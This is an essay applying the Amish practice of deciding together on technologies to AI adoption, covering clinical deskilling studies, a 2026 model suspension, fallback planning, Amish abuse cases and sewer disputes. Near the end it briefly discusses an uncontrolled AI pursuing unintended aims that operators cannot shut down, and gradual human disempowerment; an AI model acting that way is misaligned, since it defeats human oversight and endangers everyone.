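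Anderson has an interest in the argument, since he co-founded the journal that published it and his own work is more statistical. Scholars in other fields also cite a few famous books heavily, and a much-cited book may just be good. But his criticism bears directly on the evidence about technology. Kraybill and Nolt have written together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even Choy, an outsider to the field with an unflattering theory, got his data on affiliations from McConnell and thanked Kraybill and Nolt for their comments.

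Much of the fieldwork comes from the three largest settlements, where only about a quarter of the Amish live. Interviewers there mostly meet members willing to talk to outsiders and seldom meet people who have left.

### Schooling and the price of leaving

Ems admires the Amish approach but lists its drawbacks as little formal education, limited medicine, strictly enforced gender roles, and shunning that "can be devastating". Some of these drawbacks are also reasons people stay.

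Schooling is the clearest example. Johnson-Weiner recounts in *Yoder in the 21st Century* that in 1968, officials in New Glarus, Wisconsin, charged three Amish fathers with breaking the state's compulsory attendance law. The case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for the Amish in 1972. An eighth-grade education may be enough for a carpenter who means to remain Amish. But someone who leaves at 25 has to compete for work with people who have at least four more years of school, and others chose to end his schooling when he was a child.

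Greksa and Korbin write that people who leave before baptism know they will see less of their families and get less help from them. Choy adds that members may "draw back" from those who leave, particularly in stricter churches. People who leave after baptism lose much more, and may lose nearly all contact with their families. A retention rate counts both people who stay gladly and people who stay because they cannot face these losses, so the 97% rate in the Andy Weaver churches partly reflects how much people lose by leaving.

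The limits probably burden women more than men. Married Amish women have an average of 7.2 children by age 50, according to Anderson, and Choy notes that they rarely work outside the home. Old Order rules forbid members to initiate a divorce. A wife who wants to leave her husband may have no wages, car or qualifications, and would have to break her baptismal promise to end the marriage. In Geauga, men and women left the Amish at about the same rate, but in Elkhart-LaGrange men were about twice as likely to leave. Women there may have been more content, or they may have found it harder to leave.

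### Abuse and the authority of the church

On 9 November 2026, more than 100 Amish people met in Millersburg, Ohio, in Holmes County, to discuss sexual abuse and domestic violence. Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, told them that many victims suffer in silence and that church leaders often victimise again those who come forward. Smith, who reported the meeting for the Associated Press, describes several recent cases in Plain communities. In September, sheriff's officers in neighbouring Wayne County arrested a bishop for allegedly failing to report suspected child abuse; a prosecutor is reviewing the case. In July, a court elsewhere in Ohio sentenced a man to at least 31 years in prison for molesting two girls, who said their Amish community had rejected them for telling the truth. A prosecutor in Lancaster County said some victims of another man had withdrawn their accounts after Plain people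 "stared down" the witnesses at a hearing.

An Amish Restoration Team has handled abuse cases in the Holmes-Wayne area since 2016 and has trained church districts. One of its members, Mark Hochstetler, told Smith that when the team believes someone has committed a crime, it often arranges for the victim to see a licensed counsellor, who must report abuse under Ohio law. He opposes requiring the team to always call the police, because he thinks victims would then be afraid to ask for help, often because the offender is a relative they love. That is a real difficulty, but under his arrangement the police may not hear of a crime unless church members decide to send the victim to a counsellor. Detective Jim Henry, who has investigated sex crimes in both counties for years, said that most offenders will do it again if they get the chance.

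The technology rules work because members watch one another and the congregation can punish disobedience severely. The same conditions can keep a victim of abuse quiet. If she accuses a respected man, she may lose her place in the church and the people she depends on for company and practical help, and the leaders who hear her complaint may be his friends or relatives.

Judging a tool by the dependence it creates can also lead to the wrong decision here. A church that settles its own affairs has reason to discourage calling the sheriff, since that means relying on outsiders, but outsiders may be the only people with no ties to the accused. Keeping the telephone at the end of the lane discourages calls to the sheriff as well as idle ones.

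None of this shows that limits on technology cause abuse, or that a community is wrong to decide together which tools to use. Smith reports individual cases, which cannot show whether abuse is more or less common among the Amish than among their non-Amish neighbours, and abuse has come to light in many churches whose members drive cars and own smartphones. The danger is in giving the same few men so much influence over tools, accusations and who may remain a member. A church could still set rules about telephones and leave crimes to the police. Detective Kirk Shelly proposed essentially this in his letter to the Wayne County bishops, where he said he had not come to tell them how to lead their churches.

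## Applying the test inside an organisation

A hospital, school, firm or public agency can borrow the Amish habit of deciding about a tool as a group and revisiting the decision later, though it cannot hold its staff to a baptismal promise and should not want to. Ems does not think the Amish model can be applied wholesale to modern life, but she argues that deciding collectively how to use smartphones, social media and AI would help people resist the harm these technologies do.

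An organisation considering an AI system could take five steps: name the kind of dependence the system would create, run a trial it can end, choose terms of use, keep a fallback and practise using it, and set a review date. No Amish church follows this list, and no published proposal contains all of it. Each step has an Amish precedent or a published source, but the sequence, the arithmetic and most of the practical detail are inferred from these precedents and sources.

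### Deciding what the tool is for

Three writers who recommend the Amish approach to AI think people have something to settle before they evaluate any product. Brian Boyd argues this at greatest length in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, summer 2024). He took the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. Boyd thinks Americans do this backwards, by letting a technology spread and then writing an ethics for it. He wants communities to agree first on the ends AI should serve, then choose the kinds of AI that serve them and give up the rest.

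His plan requires a group that shares some idea of a good life, and he admits that many institutions lack one. He doubts that even a school district superintendent, who answers to too many people, could have a coherent enough view of education to decide how classrooms should use AI. This is a real obstacle for a school but a smaller one for a hospital department, because doctors who disagree about the good life can still agree that they want to find tumours early and train successors who can do the same.

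Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, shows why the purpose has to come first. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), he writes that he used to let students brainstorm and summarise documents with ChatGPT but warned them not to trust its accuracy. Then he tried NotebookLM, a Google system that answers from documents the user supplies. It footnoted its answers and indicated when the documents did not cover his question. He would have graded its summaries fairly well if a graduate student had submitted them as a literature review. His warning about accuracy no longer gave students much reason to do the reading themselves, and he feared that they, and he, would lose the ability to connect unrelated pieces of information. He asked whether scholars could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from these tools and whether the changes are worth what would be lost.

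Zuckerman does not say what the scholars should conclude, but his experience suggests that a rule based on a tool's faults will lapse when the tool improves, and AI has improved enormously since 2024. If a university instead bases its rule on wanting students to learn to synthesise what they read, the reason will still hold however much AI improves.

Dixie Dillon Lane's essay in Front Porch Republic applies her argument about categories to schools. She writes that a school trying to catch up with technology has skipped the question of what role generative AI should have in education, if any. She recommends starting with a general rule for or against AI in the classroom and then making exceptions. This is risky because "AI in education" covers both software that writes a pupil's essay and software that describes a diagram to a blind pupil. Categories based on the task, such as writing that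 teachers will grade, would probably work better than categories based on the technology.

### Naming the dependence

Suppose a hospital is considering software that watches the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and marks possible growths on the screen. All four meanings of dependence apply. The hospital would rely on the manufacturer, and on any government that can give the manufacturer orders. Junior doctors might ask senior colleagues for a second opinion less often. Boyd describes a similar case, in which a university student gets comments on her essay from a chatbot and stops going to the writing centre. If neighbouring hospitals advertise the software, patients may come to expect it.

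Doctors may also find it hard to stop. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference in New York that clinicians already depend on their technology. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said, as Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

An organisation should also ask which skills its staff would stop using. Amish people seldom mention this worry to visitors, perhaps because their rules keep so many old skills in daily use. A family that drives a buggy every day does not need to practise for a day when the hired van does not come. Doctors in a hospital that uses software for every patient get no such regular practice, and if they forget how to work without the software, the hospital cannot easily reverse any of the other kinds of dependence.

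### A trial that can end

In Kevin Kelly's account, an Amish enthusiast may try a new gadget because he has agreed to give it up if his church decides against it. An organisation can let a department try a new tool on the same condition. Before the trial starts, it would write down the end date, the results that would stop the trial early, and who will switch the system off. The Amish can rely on neighbours to remember the promise, but a firm needs a written record because its staff come and go.

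Cody Cook's essay *A Third Way*, for the Institute for Family Studies, recommends the Amish approach to parents. Cook also wants a "period of discernment" before people adopt an innovation, but he does not say how long it should last or what to look for. A Norwegian study suggests an answer, although its researchers did not set out to copy the Amish. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors who each aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies without detection software, then 100 with it, and then 100 after the researchers had taken it away.

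Most pilot schemes lack the third phase, in which the tool is removed. A pilot that only compares results before and during use can show that a tool helps, but it can't show how well people work once they have to give it up. Planning the removal from the start also means nobody has to persuade anyone to end the trial.

### Terms of use

An organisation can attach conditions to a tool, as Amish churches do. The whole crew can overhear calls on a black-box phone, and a law firm could similarly have its lawyers consult a chatbot through a shared account that colleagues can read. A benefits agency could have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the software's recommendation, so that they notice when they are deferring to it. Both examples are inferences, and neither has been tested in a trial.

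It is harder to decide who should use the tool. In Norway, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies without the software and 39.5% with it. The six experienced doctors did no better with it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore favour giving the software mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers.

But trainees may also have the most to lose. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, argued in The Guardian that doctors who forget how to reason may recover the ability, while those who never learned may not. *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, retells their example of a trainee who has to list the possible diagnoses for a patient. She used to struggle, leave some out and learn from the embarrassment. Now a medical chatbot gives her a nearly perfect list.

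*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work.

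The Norwegian trainees did not seem to suffer in this way, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. That suggests a compromise in which learners work unaided until they reach a set standard, then get the tool. Amish churches do something similar when they keep their strictest technology rules for the school. Some hospitals already treat trainees separately. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

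Staff will also need to know the reason for a rule to follow it when nobody is checking. Sam, an Amish businessman, told Ems that his people must teach the young "the why" of what they cannot do. A programmer who hears only that the assistant is off limits on Fridays will probably find the rule a nuisance and look for a way round it.

### Does working with AI erode the fallback?

The best-known evidence that it does is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found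 one in 22.4% of examinations done without the software (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop of six per hundred is relative to never having had the software. A hospital that lost the software overnight would see a smaller drop, about three patients per hundred, because the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it on. If the figures are right, detection had already fallen by the other three per hundred while the software was running, though that part of the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

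The study was not randomised, and the centres changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose by about three-quarters. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. That would be better for a hospital, because doctors can presumably change a habit back faster than they can relearn a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills and treats the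 Polish result as an early signal.

The Norwegian trial is more reassuring. After the researchers removed the software, the experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of colonoscopies, down from 28.3% at the start, and the less experienced doctors in 36.3%, up from 31.9%. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so the effect in Poland may fade once doctors stop using it completely. If so, the Norwegian result is the better guide to what happens when an organisation withdraws a tool.

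The two studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software arrived as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths, which the Norwegian study would not have counted.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital over three years and found that doctors' detection without the software did not decline. But a letter about the data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that doctors without the software found more of the larger growths, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors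 with trivial growths. If so, a hospital's adenoma detection rate could rise while its doctors missed more of the dangerous growths.

Experienced doctors can probably go back to unaided colonoscopy after a few months with AI without much harm to their patients. Nobody knows whether that holds after ten years. The best clue is a 2018 study, described by Lenharo, of accountants whose firm had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When the firm lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

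### What practice costs

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that hospitals schedule "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and audit doctors' results with and without AI separately. They accept that doctors may practise some skills less, as long as the hospital preserves those it will need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Bajaj and Sakran similarly want trainees to handle some cases without AI, just as American regulators advise pilots to switch off the autopilot regularly.

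The Polish doctors were already doing this, however. The software was off for nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period, on days they did not choose. If their skill really declined, alternating days did not protect it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" yet. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards anyway.

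When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they also find adenomas in fewer of them. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, cites 28 randomised trials in which doctors with AI found adenomas in about 20% more patients. The following figures combine that result with the Polish detection rates.

| Situation | Patients with an adenoma found, per 100 |
|---|---|
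| With the software, if it helps as much as in the trials | 34 |
| Without it, if doctors keep their skill | 28 |
| Without it, if their skill declines as in Poland | 22 |

On these figures, for every hundred colonoscopies that a hospital sets aside for practice without the software, doctors miss about six findings that they would have caught with it. If the practice works, they catch about six more findings in every hundred colonoscopies they perform during an outage. Practice on patients therefore prevents as many missed findings as it causes only if the hospital expects to perform about as many colonoscopies during outages as it sets aside for practice.

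If a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and loses its software for 19 days every year, the outage would affect about 52 patients. Doctors whose skills had eroded would miss about three adenomas in those patients that practised doctors would have found. The clinic would miss about the same number if it did 5% of its colonoscopies without the software for practice. If such an outage came only once in five years, the clinic could justify about ten practice colonoscopies a year, which is probably too few to maintain anyone's skill.

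This favours the simulation that van de Sande and colleagues suggest. Doctors could search recorded examinations for growths with the software off, then compare their answers with the known findings. This would show them what they had missed, which an ordinary day without the software does not, and it would put no patient at risk. There are hints in the Polish figures that eroded skill also makes doctors worse with the software on. If so, practice would help patients every day, and a hospital could justify much more of it.

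### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Organisations had a real withdrawal to learn from in 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers. The company had no way to check users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

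The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The models became available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare.

Few customers have described what they did while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable. A writer for ServeTheHome, in *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at the task. Security teams had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In the same article, Camille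 Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Amish bishops in Lancaster County have faced the same problem when restricting mobile phones.

The damage seems to have been small, mainly because people had barely begun to depend on the models. The order came just days after Anthropic unveiled them, according to Tom's Guide in *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, so hardly anyone had forgotten how to work without them. Customers could also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig urged companies to consider what they needed to do about business continuity.

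An older model from the same supplier is a good fallback if one product disappears, but not if the supplier itself disappears. For more protection, a company can arrange access to a rival's model or download an open one and run it on its own computers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. A downloaded model is a bit like the diesel tank behind an Amish workshop, because the owner relied on outsiders to get it but they can't cut off access to it afterwards.

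Either way, the company has to try the fallback before it needs it. The ServeTheHome writer turned to an older model and found that it could not do the job. A firm could switch off its main model for a day every few months, run the work on the fallback, and note what breaks. This would slow the firm's work for a day, but would be much less harmful than practising on patients.

### A date for review

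An organisation needs a fixed review date even more than an Amish church does, because it has no event like communion that requires its staff to agree. The Amish counsel meeting usually leaves the rules unchanged. But for an AI system, it would be safer to let permission expire on the review date unless the people responsible renew it, to guard against drift.

The review should compare results with and without the tool, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. It should also check whether people are using the tool for jobs nobody approved, and whether the product is still the one the organisation tested. A supplier can replace the model behind a service overnight, much as mobile phones gained cameras and internet access after Amish builders had started using them.

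Outside evidence also changes. A hospital that reviewed its colonoscopy software in September 2025 would have seen the Polish study and might have switched the software off. By February 2026 it would have had reason to check which growths its doctors were finding, and by June it would have had less reason to worry about lost skill because of the Norwegian trial. A decision made at any of those points would have been out of date within a year.

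### When refusing does harm

The most serious objection to this caution is that an organisation that refuses a useful tool to protect its independence deprives other people of the tool's benefits. If the software works as well as it did in the 28 trials, the clinic with 1,000 colonoscopies a year would find adenomas in about 57 more patients. Suppose the doctors' skill eroded as in Poland and the software failed for 19 days every year. Refusing the software would still be indefensible, because the clinic would find adenomas in about 54 more patients while it was working and miss them in only about three more during the outage.

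The extra growths found in the trials were mostly very small, so the benefit in lives is much less certain than these numbers suggest. By the Polish centres' own figures, doctors did no better with the software than before they had it. That is a good reason for a hospital to measure its own results, but it doesn't justify refusing every tool that might create dependence. The case for refusing is weaker still in diagnosis. Tanner cites a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians on demanding diagnostic tests. That model is more than two years old, and current ones are far more capable.

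Skills can also become unnecessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, said at the same conference as Poon that he used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. An organisation that had insisted on teaching every surgeon the old skill would have spent years training them in something they rarely needed.

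Chehade's example turned out well because the technology kept improving and because a hospital owns its surgical instruments, so surgeons can count on having them. Depending on a rented AI model is riskier, but it can still be worthwhile when the benefit is large and measured, another supplier could take over, and someone on the staff can still tell when the tool is wrong. The Amish farmers who adopted genetically modified corn made roughly this choice, since the seed helped them a lot and they could go back to ordinary corn the next spring.

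How long people could bear an interruption also matters. A marketing department that loses its software can write its own slogans for three weeks, even if they are worse. If a benefits agency lost its software and its staff no longer knew how to calculate a payment, families would be left without money for food. The agency should therefore keep people who can do the calculation by hand, even if the software is better at it and the agency never expects to lose it.

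## Technologies that one community cannot refuse alone

A benefits agency can decide on its own to keep staff who work out payments by hand. But a firm or even a whole country that turns down a powerful technology often still has to live with what everyone else does with it. The Amish have mostly escaped this problem, largely because of the society around them.

### What the Amish get from everyone else

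"The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore told Quartz. They watch what a new technology does to their neighbours and then decide whether they want it. When he asked an Amish man about cars, the man's first answer was "Look what they did to your society." A church that takes twenty years to decide on a device can use twenty years of evidence from other people, who bear any harm the device does in the meantime.

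Wetmore said that the Amish don't go to a doctor for a cold but will use the latest treatments for cancer, so they benefit from risks that other people took. He thought that people who lived as the Amish do would accept dying younger rather than work to lengthen lives. The Amish also refuse military service but live in a country that other people defend.

| What the Amish rely on | Could a country rely on it? | Could humanity? |
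|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who try technologies first | Yes, if the effects stay where the trial is | No |
| Outside customers | Yes, unless buyers insist on the technology | No |
| Outside hospitals, drivers and suppliers | Partly, through imports | No |
| A stronger power that protects them and mostly leaves them alone | Only with a reliable ally | No |

Humanity as a whole has no outside group to learn from, but it can try a technology in one place before using it everywhere. Wetmore made this point about self-driving cars after one of Uber's killed Elaine Herzberg less than a mile from where he was speaking in Arizona. He accepted that companies would have to test the cars on real streets, but objected that local people had no say in where and when. He added that nobody has to test a technology "on everyone all at once". This approach suits cars, because a crash harms only people nearby,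 but it helps much less with software that a company releases worldwide on a single day, or with anything that can copy itself.

### Should technology be as central to politics as it is to the Amish?

In *Learning from the Amish* (2023), the philosopher Mathias Risse argues that in the age of AI, technology and its regulation should be about as central to mainstream politics as they are to Amish life. His reason is that technology is political, though many people still think it is neutral. He complains that political philosophers and philosophers of technology have mostly worked separately. The main exception is the Marxists, who have long studied technology's role in history. Risse draws on their work to identify three senses in which technology is political, and argues that followers of John Rawls also have good reason to accept versions of these.

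Rawls, an American liberal philosopher, assumed that the citizens of a free country will never agree about how to live, whereas every member of an Amish church has vowed to live by the same rules. This is why the claim that even Rawlsians should treat technology as a political matter is the important one here. If it is true, a country doesn't need a common faith to treat technology that way. That seems right to me, because taxes are central to politics even though people disagree bitterly about them.

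The Amish way of reaching a decision is much harder to copy. A district must be united before it holds communion. If it has 60 baptised members, each with an independent 1% chance of objecting to a rule, all 60 will agree about 55% of the time. With the same odds, all 1,000 voters in a town would agree about once in 23,000 attempts. Real neighbours influence one another, so their chances aren't independent, but that probably helps a small congregation more than a town. A country has to decide by majority, and the people it outvotes can't leave as easily as the losers of the refrigerator dispute, who moved to stricter churches in Michigan.

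A country also has a harder time enforcing its decision than an Amish community does. Front Porch Republic's *Steel-Manning the Amish* quotes Kraybill and his co-authors, who wrote that Amish control of technology has been moderately successful "only because it has been a collective project". National laws are collective too, but a country needs inspectors to enforce them because most citizens never promised to keep them and their neighbours are not watching for a forbidden device.

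Banning a technology probably depends less on shared values as the danger grows. Citizens would struggle to agree on whether smartphones are good for family life, because they disagree about what family life should be. Hardly anyone wants to die in a pandemic, so a ban on designing deadly viruses requires much less agreement about values. But one country's law does little to keep a virus out.

### Rivals who adopt it anyway

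*The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, the LessWrong post about Friedman's book, gives competition as one reason other people will find the Amish hard to copy. It argues that an Amish shop can close on Sundays because no other shop opens then. This exaggerates how cut off the Amish are. Their furniture makers sell to outsiders, who can buy a table elsewhere on Sundays. But because the rule is shared, no member loses trade to another, and that must make it easier to keep.

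The post describes its author's attempt to keep a 10 p.m. bedtime, which failed because the events he went to often lasted past midnight. It concludes that people should look for rules that work without cooperation from anyone outside their household or organisation. This is sensible advice for a household, but applied to countries it would rule out most limits on any technology that gives its users an advantage over everyone else.

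Competition pushed Amish builders towards mobile phones, but governments face much greater pressure to keep up in weapons. An Amish firm that falls behind its competitors earns less money, and if it fails, its owner can find other work among people who will help him. A country that falls behind in weapons might lose its independence, and with it the power to refuse anything else. Even so, most countries have done without nuclear weapons, many of them under an ally's protection, and a government that says it has no choice may just prefer to be ahead.

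### Harms that reach the people who refused

Much of the harm that the Amish feared from cars would have fallen on the families who owned them, and a church could prevent most of that harm by giving up ownership. But some of the harm reached everybody, because even families who never bought a car lost the street as a place for their children to play. Wetmore told Quartz that in 1915 New York's children played in the street, where some neighbour was always looking out of a window. By the 1930s Americans had decided to give the street to cars and teach children to keep out of the way.

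An engineered pandemic would be a far worse case. A Swartzentruber family with no telephone could still catch the disease from a driver or a customer. An AI out of control, meaning a system that pursues aims its operators did not intend and that they can't shut down, could also harm people who never used it. Amish farms would cope better than most for a while if it disabled the power grid, but never having used it would not protect the Amish if it was trying to harm people in general.

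One refusal can do little to reduce a shared danger. Suppose ten developers are each building a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster that reaches everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is 40%. It falls to zero if all ten stop, but only to 37% if one does. The developer who stopped has given up all the benefits of the technology and still faces nearly all of the danger.

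Anyone who recommends refusing a technology on the Amish model should first ask who gets hurt when somebody else uses it. A television mostly harms the household that owns it, but a dangerous virus could harm anyone, so refusing it is worthwhile mainly if that persuades others to refuse as well.

### When the government requires the technology

A government can also take away a community's option to refuse. Sugar Grove Township in Pennsylvania has about 1,500 residents, a quarter of them Old Order Amish. In 2004 the township ordered the owner of every building within 150 feet of the sewer to connect, which required an electric pump. The Amish there, who used outdoor privies without running water, refused to connect.

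One couple, Joseph and Barbara Yoder, fought the order for years. In *Yoder v. Sugar Grove Area Sewer Authority* (Simpson, 2018), the appeal court upheld the requirement to use the electric pump. The trial court had accepted that the couple's beliefs were sincere. But it noted that they sometimes used telephones and rode in motor vehicles, and that a witness had seen them with a circular saw, so it rated the harm of a pump they would never see as only "moderate". Amish churches distinguish riding in a car from owning one, but the court counted the rides as evidence that the couple's objection to electricity was not very strong. Officials may later use a community's compromises against it.

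In January 2025, after that ruling, the federal government sued the township and its sewage authority under a law that protects religious groups from burdensome land-use rules, and filed a settlement the same day. By then, according to the Justice Department's *Consent Order* (2025), the township and the authority had imposed more than $200,000 in liens, fines and judgments on Amish owners, and two Amish residents had criminal convictions. The Justice Department's *United States v Sugar Grove Township (W.D. Pa.)* records that a judge entered the order on 18 March 2025. The order exempts owners who have a sincere religious objection, already owned an unconnected property and apply in writing. It also cancels their penalties and returns a church schoolhouse. The township admitted no liability.

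The judges and the federal lawyers differed on public health because they were considering different questions. The trial court saw a serious threat, while the federal lawyers found that the privies did not endanger other residents, according to The Post-Journal's *Old Order Amish Win Religious Freedom Lawsuit* (2025). Earlier rulings had settled that the Yoders must connect, so the court in 2018 compared an electric pump with an untested connection that might break down. The federal lawyers asked whether the Amish needed to connect at all. The dissenting judge in 2018 had raised much the same issue. ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump* reports her view that the township had neglected other sanitary ways to dispose of the sewage.

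The dispute in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, is unresolved, and nearly everything public about it comes from lawyers for two Amish congregations. According to a September 2026 release from First Liberty, a legal organisation that works on religious freedom, the county moved its building applications entirely online in 2022 and made no exception for the Amish for several months. It brought back paper forms after a state legislator intervened, but with a $50 fee, and hardly anyone except the Amish uses them. In the meantime, many Amish people had built without permits and faced charges. The lawyers also object to the building code itself, so removing the fee would not end the dispute.

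CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) has a misleading headline. In a letter to the county, published by First Liberty (2026), the lawyers blame one jailing on a resident's inability to keep up with fines and court dates. Hallowell (2026), in *First Liberty*, recounts that one of the lawyers told a reporter the man had lived in his house for about five years before the county cited him. If that is right, he moved in by about the middle of 2021, before applications went online, so the online form can't be what stopped him from applying before he built. The county has said only that its lawyers cannot comment on ongoing cases. The residents' lawyers asked for a reply by 8 September, and no settlement or lawsuit had become public by early December.

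The Amish have often won such disputes. The journalist Steve Karnowski reported that in 2023 a Minnesota appeals court sided with Swartzentruber families whom Fillmore County had told to install septic systems. When the case was before the Supreme Court earlier, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that nobody should have to "choose between their farms and their faith", a line quoted by the ACLU of Michigan.

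These victories offer little to anyone whose objection isn't religious. A Sugar Grove resident who simply disliked depending on an electricity company could not have claimed the exemption. The township could accommodate the Amish because only about 14 of their properties were close enough to the sewer to fall under the order, but it could not run a sewer if most residents opted out. Religious freedom law also doesn't require customers to keep sending orders by fax.

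### Institutions that stop needing people

The dangers discussed so far come from technology that somebody else uses or imposes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their society even if no AI attacked them and no government forced AI on them.

In the paper's account, large institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't work without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has one less reason to keep people content. People can still vote and shop, but they have less influence, because people without wages have little to spend and a government that doesn't need their taxes or labour has less to fear from them.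 The effects also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence politics and culture in ways that favour more AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become permanent.

A government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more safely than one that has to tax them, which gives a rough idea of the mechanism. Norway shows, though, that oil revenue alone doesn't make a government ignore its citizens.

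The most important objection is that people would have AI too. If each person's system did what that person wanted, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them do something about it. I find this only partly reassuring. A company's AI might tell the company's owner that replacing the staff will weaken everyone's position in the long run, and the owner might replace them anyway because his competitors are doing so. Obedient AI helps if people can already act together, and it might make that easier, but it doesn't remove the competition.

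Another reply is that people can have power without working. Politicians court pensioners, for example. Voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, or citizens could own shares in them. This might well succeed if voters acted while governments still needed them. It would be riskier later, because pensioners have always lived among workers and soldiers whom the state needed.

Sceptics can also point out that earlier machines destroyed many jobs, yet wages rose and more people got the vote. But those machines left plenty of work that only people could do, and the paper is about what happens if that stops being true. How much this history matters depends on whether people will always find work that AI can't do better or more cheaply.

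The Amish question covers both whom a tool makes people depend on and whom it lets them stop needing. Most discussion of AI covers only the first. A family that drives to the shop for eggs stops needing its neighbour, who loses something without having made any decision. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss on the scale of a state. A legislature considering AI for a tax office or an army could therefore ask whom the government would no longer need, as well as what would happen if the system failed. Keeping enough officials and soldiers to do the work protects the public against an outage, and it also preserves the ability of those officials and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

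Being needed can bring some bargaining power, as it apparently did for Amish dairy farmers over Sunday milk collections. But it does not guarantee good treatment, since slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved. The people who are needed must also have some freedom to withhold their work, and a plan that merely kept people busy would not meet that condition.

### Refusing together

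If one refusal achieves little, the obvious remedy is for everyone to refuse at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would attempt this for American developers. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

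The best argument for the bill is that, at least within the United States, it would remove the excuse that someone else will build the system anyway. A company that stops alone loses its customers to the others and barely reduces the danger, but a law would stop them all at once, much as a district's rule stops every member. Supporters can also argue that a few companies should not decide whether to build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, because it would put everybody at risk. Banning precursors also makes sense if the finished system might be impossible to switch off.

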